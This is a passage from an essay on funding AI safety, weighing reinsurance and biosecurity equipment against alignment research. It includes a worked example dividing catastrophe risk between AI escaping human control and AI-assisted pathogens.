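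Reinsurance would tie up much more money than it spends. If a foundation set aside $5 billion and had a 2% chance each year of losing all of it, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, partly offset by premiums. Reinsurance pays for damage after it happens. It prevents damage only if insurers demand better safety measures, and cheap cover could make customers more careless. To set sensible conditions and prices, insurers would need people who can judge the risks of AI systems, the same people METR and the AI companies are trying to hire.

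### Whether all of this is AI safety

Spending on masks and insurance easily adds up to a large total, but it doesn't help anyone control an advanced AI. Pathways AI also proposes subsidising AI for tax and customs offices in poorer countries. That might be an excellent use of charitable money, but counting it as AI safety would make the field seem able to use more money without making it better able to prevent a disaster. Chuzeville avoids this problem by counting only "strict AI safety".

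The reply is that donors should care about reducing harm, whatever they call the work. If a million dollars of air filters prevents more deaths than a million dollars of alignment research, a donor should buy the filters. Zaremba says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now sees alignment as "only one part of the puzzle".

Spending billions on equipment can make sense without many more specialists, as long as the donor keeps track of which danger each purchase reduces. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with seven percentage points coming from AI systems that escape human control and three from people who use AI to make pathogens. Equipment that halves the second risk would lower the total to 8.5%, which could be very good value for a few billion dollars. Even perfect equipment would leave the 7% risk from escaped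 AI, minus any cases where the AI also relied on a pathogen. To reduce the rest, the donor would still need research or laws that help people keep control of AI.
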